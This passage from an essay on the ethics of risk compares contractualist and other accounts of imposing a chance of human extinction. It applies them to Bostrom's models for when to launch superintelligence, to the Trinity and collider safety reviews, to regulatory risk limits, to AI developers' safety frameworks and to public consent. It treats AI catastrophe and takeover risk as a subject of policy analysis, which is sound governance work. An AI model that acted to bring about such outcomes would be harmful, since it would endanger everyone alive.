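Critics of the view include Joe Horton and Korbinian Rüger. Horton argues that trying to minimise the strongest complaint has implausible results whether we measure complaints ex ante or ex post. A common objection to the ex ante view is that it makes too much depend on ignorance. Suppose a company plans to sell a product that poses a separate risk to each person, and a genetic test could show which 82 million people it would kill. Without the test, nobody can complain of more than a 1% chance of death, but with it, 82 million people have the strongest possible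 complaint. The same people die either way, yet the company has a reason not to run the test. Defenders can reply that the company wrongs people by refusing to run it. That seems right, but it doesn't help if no such test exists.

The ex ante view can also give too little weight to how many people are harmed. Suppose we can either save one man's leg or protect a million people from a one-in-1,000 risk of death. Losing a leg is surely worse than a one-in-1,000 chance of dying, so on this view we should save the leg and let about 1,000 people die. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, discusses the conflict between saving the greatest number and saving those most at risk. He finds that ex ante contractualism fits our intuitions in many such cases but perhaps not all, and concludes that it may be only part of an ethics of risk. That is a large concession, but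 the view can still explain why singling people out is wrong.

Judging a plan by each person's prospects beforehand also seems to permit almost any atrocity, as long as a lottery picks the victims. If lethal experiments on 1,000 people would produce a cure for a disease that threatens everybody, then agreeing to pick the 1,000 at random improves everyone's prospects. Frick replies with a decomposition test, which requires that we can justify each stage of a plan to each person when we carry it out. The lottery plan fails because the experimenter cannot justify the experiment to someone who has already been picked. A developer whose product carried a separate risk for each person would face the same test if it began to learn who the victims were.

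### When everyone gets the same outcome

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2013), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, offer a more systematic argument against judging by prospects. Adam and Bill are ten years old and about to go blind. A stranger, Teresa, can give them one of two medicines. The first leaves both with considerably impaired sight, which Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve rate at 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. The second fully restores one boy's sight and leaves the other with a severe impairment, rated 0.65, and each boy is equally likely to be the one cured. The second medicine gives each boy an expected 0.825, so it is better for both ex ante.

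Teresa nevertheless knows that one boy will end up at 0.65. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that she rightly gives extra weight to helping whoever is worse off, so she would choose the first medicine if she knew which boy it would be. She would make that choice whichever boy it was, so she doesn't need to find out. Their principle is that if you know you would rightly rank two options the same way whatever the facts turned out to be, you should rank them that way now.

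In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force advised against routine mammograms for women in their forties, because it judged that the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefits. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think this was not a sufficient reason, because the decision left some women to die early of undiagnosed cancer.

The principle counts against imposing separate risks for a modest benefit. We don't know who the 82 million victims will be, but we know we would refuse if we had a list of their names, whoever was on it, so we should also refuse without the list.

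When everyone shares the same fate, we don't know what we would choose with full information, because we would go ahead if everyone was going to live and stop if everyone was going to die. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that their argument has no force when everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated. The critics' complaint about ignorance has no force here either, because there are no hidden victims whose names we might learn and no one who gains from their deaths.

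In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2010) builds this difference into a formula. For each possible outcome, we find the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it. Fleurbaey calls this level the equally distributed equivalent. We then average the equivalents, weighting each by the probability of its outcome. If we dislike inequality, the equivalent is lower than the outcome's average well-being. Under this method, we judge a risk ex post when we know the final distribution in advance, and ex ante when the risk creates no inequality.

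To see what this means for our example, score each survivor 1 and each death 0. One simple way to penalise inequality is to average the square roots of the scores and then square the result:

- named victims or separate risks: (0.99 × √1 + 0.01 × √0)² = 0.9801
- shared fate: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

The shared fate comes out best, because it leaves nobody worse off than anybody else. The rankings so far, counting only the people alive today, are:

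| Approach | (A) Named victims | (B) Separate risks | (C) Shared fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | equal | equal | equal |
| Ex post contractualism, discounting (C) | joint worst | joint worst | best |
| Ex ante contractualism | worst | joint best | joint best |
| Fleurbaey's formula | joint worst | joint worst | best |

None of these approaches ranks the shared fate as the worst, though many people feel sure that it is. The table leaves out everyone who isn't alive yet, which explains their view better than a simple horror of large disasters would.

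### The people who would never be born

More than eight billion people would survive in each of the other two cases, but in the third humanity might end. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, discusses an estimate that 10,000 trillion people could yet live on Earth. On that figure, a 1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 100 trillion future lives, over a million times as many as the 82 million. Anyone who gives those lives even a little weight will consider the shared fate by far the worst of the three.

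It is less clear who could complain about the loss of future generations. If humanity dies out, the people who would have been born never exist, so a theory based on individuals' complaints has no complaint of theirs to consider. *If Contractualism, Then AMF* accordingly argues that contractualism favors helping the global poor over funding projects to prevent human extinction. (AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets.) But that argument is about where donors should send their money. Declining to pay for protection against a danger is very different from creating it, and people alive today can complain about the danger whatever we think about future generations.

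Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what we care about depends on other people living after us. If a cancer researcher or a parent died alone, the people and projects they cared about could carry on, but in an extinction they would lose those too. Contractualists can therefore say that each person has a stronger complaint against a shared risk of extinction than against a separate risk that gives them the same chance of dying.

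The remaining loss is all the happy lives that nobody will lead. Contractualists must either ignore it or treat it as a different kind of reason. Häggström has some sympathy for arguments from the far future, but he now thinks they are an impractical detour when AI may threaten people who are already alive. He is right that we don't need them to argue against a 10% risk, but they matter more when the risk is so small that no living person has much to fear from it.

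### Whether the gamble is good for each person

Häggström illustrates shared risk with a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to open. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everybody in the car. For a passenger with 40 years left to live, that risk means an expected loss of 0.4 years, or 146 days, which far outweighs the five minutes saved. The driver would die too, but that doesn't make the risk any more worthwhile for the passenger.

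If the benefit were larger, the answer could depend on the passenger. A 10% risk costs someone with 40 years left 4 expected years. Someone with 10 years left loses only 0.1 years from a 1% risk and 1 year from a 10% risk. In general, if p is the probability of death and L is the number of years a person has left, the gamble increases her life expectancy only if success gives her more than

p × L / (1 − p)

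extra years. At a 10% risk, that is about 4.4 years for the person with 40 years left and 1.1 years for the person with 10.

Suppose that an AI project has a 10% chance of killing everyone immediately, and otherwise gives everyone three more years of healthy life. A woman with 10 years left would see her life expectancy rise to 0.9 × 13 = 11.7 years, while her grandson, who has 60 years left, would see his fall to 0.9 × 63 = 56.7. She could reasonably want the project to go ahead, and he could reasonably want to stop it. If the risk came from a new drug, each could decide separately whether to take it, but the project exposes either both of them or neither.

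People of the same age can also rationally disagree, because some dislike risk more than others. Suppose two people who each have 40 years left are offered six extra years at a 10% risk of immediate death. One cares only about life expectancy and accepts, since 0.9 × 46 is 41.4, which is more than 40. The other values her remaining life in proportion to the square root of its length, so each additional year matters less to her than the one before. She refuses because she would want at least 9.4 extra years to take that risk.

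Tobey Scharding argues that people's differing attitudes to risk are a problem for ex ante contractualism, because cautious people could reasonably reject whatever level of risk it allows. Scharding proposes working out the population's average attitude to risk and permitting only risks that fall within it. That would stop a few bold people from deciding how much risk everyone else faces, but it would still expose people who are more cautious than average to risks they would refuse.

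### The argument that delay kills too

So far the benefits have been small, but Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make the dangers of AI a serious subject, thinks they could be enormous. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he argues that building superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for a fatal condition than playing Russian roulette. The condition is ordinary life, in which about 170,000 people die every day. At that rate, 82 million people die in 16 months, which equals the expected toll of a 1% risk of extinction. If superintelligence could cure ageing and disease, a long delay would also result in a great many deaths.

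Bostrom begins by comparing launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that with superintelligence everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, the same reasoning would allow a risk of up to a third. That is still far higher than most people would expect.

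We could also wait while researchers make the technology safer, so in Bostrom's next model the risk falls by a fixed percentage every year. Because about 2.5% of people die each year, waiting is worthwhile only while safety work reduces the risk by enough to make up for those deaths. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year, the best choice in the model is to wait about nine years and then launch with a risk of 32%. If it starts at 10%, the model's best choice is to launch immediately unless safety work can remove more than about a fifth of the remaining risk each year.

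These figures are for someone with an average of 40 years left. Putting other lifespans into the same formula shows how much people's interests differ. With the risk starting at 50% and falling by 5% a year, somebody with 10 years left should want to launch at once, while somebody with 60 years left should want to wait about 15 years. (The formula assumes that a person's chance of dying stays the same every year, so this is only a rough guide.)

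Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict. He says the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore tends to favour launching earlier. An exception is what he calls the "full cup" view, which holds that living far beyond seventy adds little to a life. On that view, the young have the most to lose and we should wait considerably longer. Bostrom rejects it, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

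Bostrom also tries to make the models more realistic. Valuing distant years less tends to lengthen the wait, but it can shorten it if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now. Allowing for people's dislike of risk also lengthens the wait, and he admits that few of us would accept a coin flip between doubling our remaining lifespan and dying immediately. His most important change is to assume that safety research will go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He then often recommends developing the technology quickly and pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that a badly designed pause could backfire, for instance by moving the work to less careful countries, and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

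Critics mostly object to what the models leave out. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom counts only people who are alive now, and only their well-being. He thinks few ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, but if it is right, launching AI for their benefit would be extreme paternalism. He is also shocked that Bostrom never mentions consent.

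Jan Kulveit makes a similar point in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He says that in Bostrom's version of the surgery, a social planner decides when to operate and the patient's wishes don't count. Other commenters point out that superintelligence could leave people enslaved, which might be worse than death, and that we could look for treatments for ageing without building it. Bostrom replies that he does not endorse his person-affecting stance, which counts only people who already exist, as the whole truth about ethics, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view. He also agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer.

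The simple model also fails to distinguish separate risks from a shared fate. Bostrom says in a footnote that his risk figure can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the model would approve of killing 97% of people by lottery so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, since 0.03 × 1,400 is 42, slightly more than 40. Almost everyone would find that monstrous, partly because the survivors would benefit from the others' deaths, which can't happen when everyone shares the same fate. But a 97% chance of extinction is hardly more attractive, and it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild. The model doesn't account for what is wrong with either option, because it measures only one of the things that matter.

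Bostrom is still right that doing nothing isn't safe either, which opponents of AI often overlook. The comparison with Russian roulette is unfair to developers who honestly expect to save lives, but the comparison with surgery is too kind to them. Surgeons operate on one patient at a time, and they may not operate on a whole town, including its healthy children, just because the average resident would benefit.

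### A fair exchange of risks

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk and asks when other people may override it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. I may drive past your house because you may drive past mine, and we are both better off than we would be in a town without cars. People can also exchange different kinds of risk, so someone who lives near a chemical plant may benefit from an airport that bothers somebody else.

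This rule requires that each person exposed gain from the arrangement and that the arrangement be fair, however large the total benefit. The rule is also more practical than asking whether each act is good for everyone, since a person can lose from one risk and still gain from the arrangement as a whole.

Superintelligence fits this rule poorly at present. A farmer in Malawi imposes no comparable risk on a developer in San Francisco, so the exchange can be fair only if the farmer receives some other benefit. If the risk is 10% and he has 40 years left, he needs about 4.4 extra years of life, or something he values as much, and good reason to think he will get it. Who benefits is central for Hansson, but Bostrom leaves it outside his analysis, though he mentions that people who take part in a successful launch, and citizens of the leading country, might gain more than others.

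The rule's weakness is that a developer could describe the system very broadly. Modern technology as a whole has been good for nearly everyone, so if AI is simply part of it, a developer could use the benefits of vaccines and electricity to justify almost any risk. To prevent this, we should ask whether the system would serve the exposed person just as well without the particular risk, or with a smaller one. A woman with a year to live can't wait ten years for safer technology, so the exchange might be fair to her. It is fair to her grandson only if he could not get much the same benefit at a lower risk by waiting.

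## What probability of catastrophe has been accepted in practice

Philosophers have not agreed on how small a probability of killing everyone would be acceptable. A few scientists have had to decide anyway, because someone had suggested that an experiment they planned might destroy the world. Regulators face a similar question, with fewer lives at stake, whenever they license a chemical plant.

### The Trinity test

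In 1942 about eight physicists were working on the theory of the atomic bomb at Berkeley when one of them, Edward Teller, asked what the explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made the surrounding nitrogen fuse too, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became director of the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. But Hans Bethe, later the head of the theoretical division, worked on the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview with Horgan (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*).

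Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up a more careful calculation in 1946, the year after the Trinity test. They compared the energy that fusion would add to a mass of hot air with the energy the air would radiate away. Even on very generous assumptions about the temperature, the air lost more energy than the reactions produced, so the fire would go out. The physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), finds their arguments convincing. He adds that they mentioned a "distant probability" of a more complicated kind of burning, and wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. They gave no figure for the chance of disaster.

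The famous three-in-a-million figure comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in a Sunday newspaper supplement. According to Buck, Arthur Compton had decided to stop the atomic bomb project if the chance of igniting the world was higher than that, and the calculations put it slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

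There are good reasons to doubt the story. Philip Ball points out in Nautilus that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview took place. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but impossible. The number is uncertain too, since Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Buck also quotes Compton as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind, which is hard to reconcile with accepting any risk at all.

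However, Kent notes that Compton apparently never corrected the article, even though it made him look as if he had gambled with everyone's life. Kent infers that he probably did say it. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". If Kent and Bethe are both right, nobody had discussed the limit Compton named or calculated the estimate he gave. That makes the episode a poor precedent, although the lack of controversy when the article appeared is interesting.

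### The collider reviews

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. After newspapers reported fears of a disaster, the laboratory's director asked four physicists to look into them, as *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts. They worried most about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary matter lacks. A dangerous strangelet would convert the nuclei around it into the same kind of matter, and eventually the whole Earth.

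Jaffe, Busza and colleagues saw no reason to delay the collider. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, they argue that a disaster would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it to last long enough to matter, those lumps to carry a negative charge, and the collider to produce them. They thought each of these unlikely. They also pointed out that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions on the Moon's surface for billions of years without destroying it.

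A second group, led by Alvaro de Rújula at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used the rate at which stars explode to put an upper bound on the danger. Over RHIC's planned ten years, they calculated, the chance of catastrophe was below 2 × 10^-8, or one in 50 million. They called this bound "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied it by the six billion people then alive:

2 × 10^-8 × 6 × 10^9 = 120 expected deaths

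Multiplying the one-in-50-million bound on the risk of catastrophe by the world's population gives 120 expected deaths. No government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so the bound could not show by itself that the machine was safe. De Rújula called the multiplication "absurd". Kent defends it by arguing that a sensible society should dislike such a chance of losing everybody at least as much as the certain loss of 120 people, and probably more.

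The Brookhaven physicists calculated three bounds on the risk, using assumptions of varying caution, and two were looser than the CERN group's. In the first version of their review, they said a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed the phrase after Kent criticised it, and in the revised version they expressly declined to say what chance would be acceptable. Their most cautious revised bound, one in 100,000, still allows 60,000 expected deaths. The CERN group made a different mistake when they said that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. If each of those 50 million decades carried a one-in-50-million risk, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be about 63%.

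These figures are upper bounds, not estimates, as Kent notes. If a bridge has carried a thousand lorries without trouble, the chance that it will collapse under the next one is probably below one in 300, but it may be one in a billion. The true risk from RHIC may have been zero, and standard physics implies that it was. The physicists believed that theory ruled out the disaster and offered the one-in-50-million bound as extra reassurance, so they never agreed to take that chance with the Earth. An AI developer whose staff think the danger is real can't appeal to their example.

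Kent wanted scientists to agree on an acceptable limit before they needed one, and suggested deriving it from British guidelines on nuclear waste. The guidelines aimed to keep the yearly chance of an accident that would typically kill about five people below one in a million, which means fewer than 0.000005 expected deaths a year. Dividing that by a world population of six billion gives a limit of roughly 10^-15 a year for an accident that kills everyone. Kent thought the limit might need to be ten million times stricter to account for the future generations who would never live.

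One objection to Kent's limit is that it ignores benefits. He partly accepts this, since discoveries at RHIC might one day save many lives, and the chance of that need not be small compared with 10^-15. Another objection is the "asteroid test", which several people involved in collider policy discussed. An asteroid has perhaps a one-in-a-billion chance of wiping us out in any year, so on this view we needn't worry about a smaller artificial risk. Kent answers that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could hardly excuse itself by pointing out that far more die of natural causes. He is right that a natural danger doesn't justify adding another, though the comparison helps people picture how small a risk is.

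CERN's safety review of its Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which opponents went to court to stop, gave no probability of catastrophe. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays striking Earth had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. They acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect, because anything a cosmic ray creates tends to keep moving at high speed, while a collider might create something slow enough to stay on Earth. For microscopic black holes, they addressed this difference by pointing to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast ones and still exist. They concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat". Four of the five worked at CERN, which doesn't make them wrong, but Kent had asked for reviews by experts with no stake in the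 experiment.

### An estimate is only as good as its argument

One of the five, Michelangelo Mangano, did mention a probability in a talk at Oxford. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), he spoke of chances below 10^-40. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a figure at face value. A safety report tells us how likely a catastrophe is if the report's argument is sound. To find how likely the catastrophe is overall, we must also allow for a mistake in the argument. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

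P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. We think there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001001

The total probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so replacing the report's figure with Mangano's 10^-40 would lower the total by only 0.1 per cent.

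A one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is a reasonable assumption. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got the same scrutiny as the top ones. Experts at Los Alamos, who had been right that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, badly underestimated a 1954 hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo. They predicted an explosion of four to eight megatons, but it reached fifteen. Their model had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

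The case for RHIC's safety also treated the Earth's survival as stronger evidence than it is. If collisions of this kind did destroy planets, only people on planets that had been lucky would be alive to consider the risk. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. After correcting for it, they still put the risk below one in a trillion a year, so the mistake was harmless, but nobody knew that when the machine was switched on.

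Suppose we would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC among the 6.5 billion people alive in 2008. The chance of catastrophe must then be below about 1.5 in ten million. By the formula, even if the chance of a serious flaw in the safety argument was only one in 10,000, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it overconfident to assume this without a further argument, and concluded that the 2008 review should not be the final assessment of the LHC's safety.

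That seems too hard on the physicists. When an engineer finds a slip in the calculations for a bridge, the bridge usually stands, and even if the argument about black holes were flawed, a black hole that eats the Earth would still be very unlikely. But it is very difficult to say how unlikely, and we can't work it out from the formula. Ord and colleagues have an answer to the complaint that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil. Physicists could describe how a strangelet would end the world, but nobody can describe how a falling pencil would, so dropping it is no more likely to do so than holding on to it.

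They also recommend relying on more than one independent argument. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The LHC physicists partly followed this advice, since their argument about dense stars was meant to hold even if black holes did not evaporate as theory predicts.

The formula makes little difference when the estimate is already high. If someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, allowing for a possible mistake could lower the figure as easily as raise it. The formula matters most when a developer claims that the danger is tiny.

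### Limits for chemical plants and dams

Regulators of dangerous installations often set two kinds of limit. One limits the risk to each individual, and many regulators set it at a one-in-a-million chance of death a year, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. The other limits the risk of accidents that kill many people at once. It is usually a curve that plots the highest acceptable yearly frequency of such accidents against the number of deaths. Regulators have used these societal-risk curves for dams and chemical plants.

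A well-known Dutch criterion for the frequency of accidents that kill N or more people is

10^-3 / N² per year

An accident that kills ten people may therefore happen at most once in 100,000 years, and one that kills 100 at most once in ten million years. Because N is squared, an accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times as rare. This builds in the special dislike of large disasters that plain counting of expected deaths leaves out. For the whole world population of 8.2 billion, the formula gives

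10^-3 / (8.2 × 10^9)² ≈ 1.5 × 10^-23 per year

If a machine had carried that risk every year since the Big Bang, the total chance of catastrophe would be about one in five trillion.

Nobody designed the criterion for human extinction, and there are several reasons not to apply it there. Regulators don't agree even about much smaller accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion. Eight billion deaths is eight million times as many. Most of the criterion's strictness also comes from squaring the number of deaths. A rule that starts from the same limit for ten deaths but keeps expected deaths constant would allow 1.2 × 10^-14 a year, which is 820 million times more. A country may well find one accident with 1,000 deaths worse than a hundred accidents with ten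 each, since it overwhelms hospitals and destroys whole communities, but we can't infer from this how steeply the limit should fall at eight billion deaths.

No one could show that an activity met such a limit either, because the chance of a mistake in the proof would be far greater than 10^-23. But anyone who gives weight to future generations could argue that the curve should be even steeper.

Another starting point is air travel, which has roughly one serious accident for every ten million commercial flights. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) suggests this rate as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk to the human species from AI. He doesn't say whether the bound applies to a year, a project or the whole history of the technology, which greatly affects how strict it is. The table puts his figure beside the others, using today's population.

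| Source of the figure | Chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Compton, according to Buck | 3 in a million, for one test | 24,600 |
| Price, from air accidents | 1 in 10 million, no period given | 820 |
| CERN group's bound for RHIC | 1 in 50 million, over ten years | 164 |
| Asteroid test | about 1 in a billion a year | 8 a year |
| Kent, from nuclear waste rules | 10^-15 a year | 0.000008 a year |
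| Dutch criterion, extended | 1.5 × 10^-23 a year | about 10^-13 a year |

The figures vary too much for any one of them to be treated as the standard, but even the highest is about 33,000 times smaller than the 10% that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave for the coming decade. Bostrom could fairly reply that AI might cure ageing, which no collider could do, and that larger benefits can justify larger risks, though the benefits would have to be very much larger.

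Limits on individual risk can be compared with estimates of AI risk without extrapolation. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Hubinger's estimate implies a risk of more than 1% a year for each person, over 100 times the unacceptable level. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects an average risk to each person of at least one in 1,000 by 2030. Spread over five years, that is about one in 5,000 a year, or twice the unacceptable level. If progress is slow, the minimum implied by the panel's figures is about one in 60,000 a year, within the range where an operator must keep reducing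 the risk. The British limits apply to a single plant, while these estimates cover all AI developers together, so a single company's share might fall below the unacceptable level.

### What AI developers have set instead

Frontier AI developers have mostly not set limits of this kind. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to say at what point severe risks from their models would be intolerable, but they left themselves free to use capability thresholds to define that point. With a capability threshold, a company promises extra precautions once a model has a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. A risk threshold would instead set the highest acceptable chance of a given amount of harm.

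*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that developers still relied mainly on capability thresholds. In Meta's 2025 framework, reaching a threshold could stop a release, while Anthropic and OpenAI used thresholds to define successive levels, each with its own safety and security measures. The companies often left out a safety margin for tests that underestimate a model's capabilities or for safeguards that fail, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for one. By contrast, under US aviation rules, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour.

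*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework a score of 7% for setting a risk tolerance. Under that framework, for example, a model crosses a threshold if it would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon of mass destruction. This describes the model fairly clearly, but not how likely anyone is to use it this way or how many people might die. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) adds that society has never agreed on a tolerable risk from AI, so there is no accepted standard for checking a company's claim that its model is safe.

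Many developers also judge a new model by how much risk it adds to what already exists. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the total risk can then climb without anyone noticing. If ten companies release models in turn, and each raises the danger by 10% over the previous model, every company can truthfully report a small increase even though the danger has grown to 2.6 times its original level.

There is still a good case for capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues recommended in 2024 that companies rely mainly on them, because testers can measure a model's capabilities far more reliably than anyone can estimate its chance of causing a catastrophe, given how few past incidents there are to learn from. A company that must show that a risk is below some limit also has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Price recalls that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at one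 in 100,000, which would have met a one-in-10,000 limit, while the engineers whom Richard Feynman asked after the *Challenger* disaster put it at about one in 100.

The same problem affects safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release. A few developers have begun to write them for particular risks, and some researchers want to use them to show that the chance of catastrophe is below an acceptable level. Suppose such an argument is 99% likely to be sound, which would be impressive for so new a technology, and that there is a 10% chance of everyone dying if it is unsound. The possibility of error alone then adds a risk of one in 1,000, or 8.2 million expected deaths.

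A company that sets a trigger based on its models' abilities, without stating a probability, still accepts whatever risk lies below that trigger, and nobody outside the company can see how much that is. Koessler and colleagues therefore proposed combining ability triggers with a stated risk limit. A company would first state the risk it considers acceptable, then work out which abilities would push the risk above that level, and test its models for them. Until risk estimates improve, the stated limit would inform decisions but not settle them. They also think regulators are the most legitimate people to set the limit. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturer, already decides how often a catastrophic failure may happen.

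## Whether the public could consent to the risk

A regulator can limit how much danger a company creates, but the regulator's approval isn't the same as agreement from the people in danger. Their agreement would matter a great deal, because a boxer who hits an opponent or a surgeon who cuts open a patient doesn't wrong someone who has agreed to it.

### What consent does

Consent waives a right. A surgeon who takes out a man's appendix without asking him assaults him, even if the operation does him good, but the same operation doesn't wrong him if he agreed to it beforehand. His waiver covers only what he agreed to, so she may not remove a kidney as well. His consent also doesn't make the operation wise, since people can consent to foolish risks.

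Consent normally counts only if the person knows what she is agreeing to, agrees voluntarily and has a real option to refuse.

Developers could partly meet the requirement that consent be informed. Patients can validly consent to an experimental operation whose odds nobody knows, if the surgeon is frank about that. The public would likewise need to hear how little anyone knows about controlling very powerful AI. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

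It is harder to make consent voluntary. Developers often say that if they stop, someone less careful will build the technology instead. If that is true, a person may well prefer that the more careful company build it. But that preference is not consent to the risk, just as a prisoner can prefer the gentler of two guards without agreeing to be in prison.

Consent requires the option to refuse, which individuals don't have when a risk is worldwide. A patient can avoid an operation by refusing it, but someone who refuses a risk of human extinction still faces it unless her refusal stops the project for everybody.

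Some people would accept the risk, and a developer who exposed only them would not violate their rights. But they can't accept it for anyone else. If 99% of the world's 8.2 billion people agreed to a 1% risk of extinction, the other 82 million would still face it without having agreed, and the expected number of deaths among them would be 820,000.

### Asking everyone

The obvious remedy is to require everyone's consent, as we expect in small groups. If four climbers share a rope and three want to try a route with a 10% chance of killing them all, it would be wrong for the three to force the fourth to join them.

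Across a whole society, the rule gives every person a veto over everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that any resident could forbid all driving in her town, and that people would block one another and create "a society of stalemates". With 8.2 billion people, a stalemate is practically certain. If only one person in a million refused, 8,200 people would refuse, some because they had misunderstood the question or were holding out for money.

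This objection to requiring everyone's consent is much stronger for small risks than for large ones. Banning driving in a town until everyone consented would be absurd, because each car poses little danger and everyone needs to get around. If a company has to drop a project because it can't persuade everyone to accept a 10% chance of death, people's lives go on much as before.

Bostrom would reply that 170,000 people already die each day, and that nobody consented to those deaths either. A man dying of a disease that superintelligence might cure could fairly resent a stranger's veto over building it. But developers need people's consent to endanger them, not to leave things as they are. The dying man's claim is a strong reason to look for a cure, perhaps by safer means, but it doesn't remove the stranger's right to refuse the risk.

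### Consent by using chatbots

People sometimes consent without saying so. If a committee chair announces that the next meeting will be on Thursday unless someone objects, and nobody speaks, the members have all agreed. Their silence counts as consent because they knew what it meant, could easily have objected, and would have changed the result by doing so.

Someone might argue that the public has agreed to AI in a similar way. In a Yahoo/YouGov (2025) survey of 1,770 US adults, 58% said they had used an AI chatbot, and 85% of those users had found chatbots helpful. Their business helps pay for the next model. Hardly anyone protests, either. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that about 300 people came to a London march in February 2026 that its organisers called the largest ever held about AI safety.

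Giving up chatbots doesn't make anyone safer. The 42% of Americans who had never used one faced the same danger as the heaviest users. David Hume made a similar point in 1748 against the idea that people consent to a government by continuing to live under it. He wrote that we might as well say a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by staying, even though he would drown if he left.

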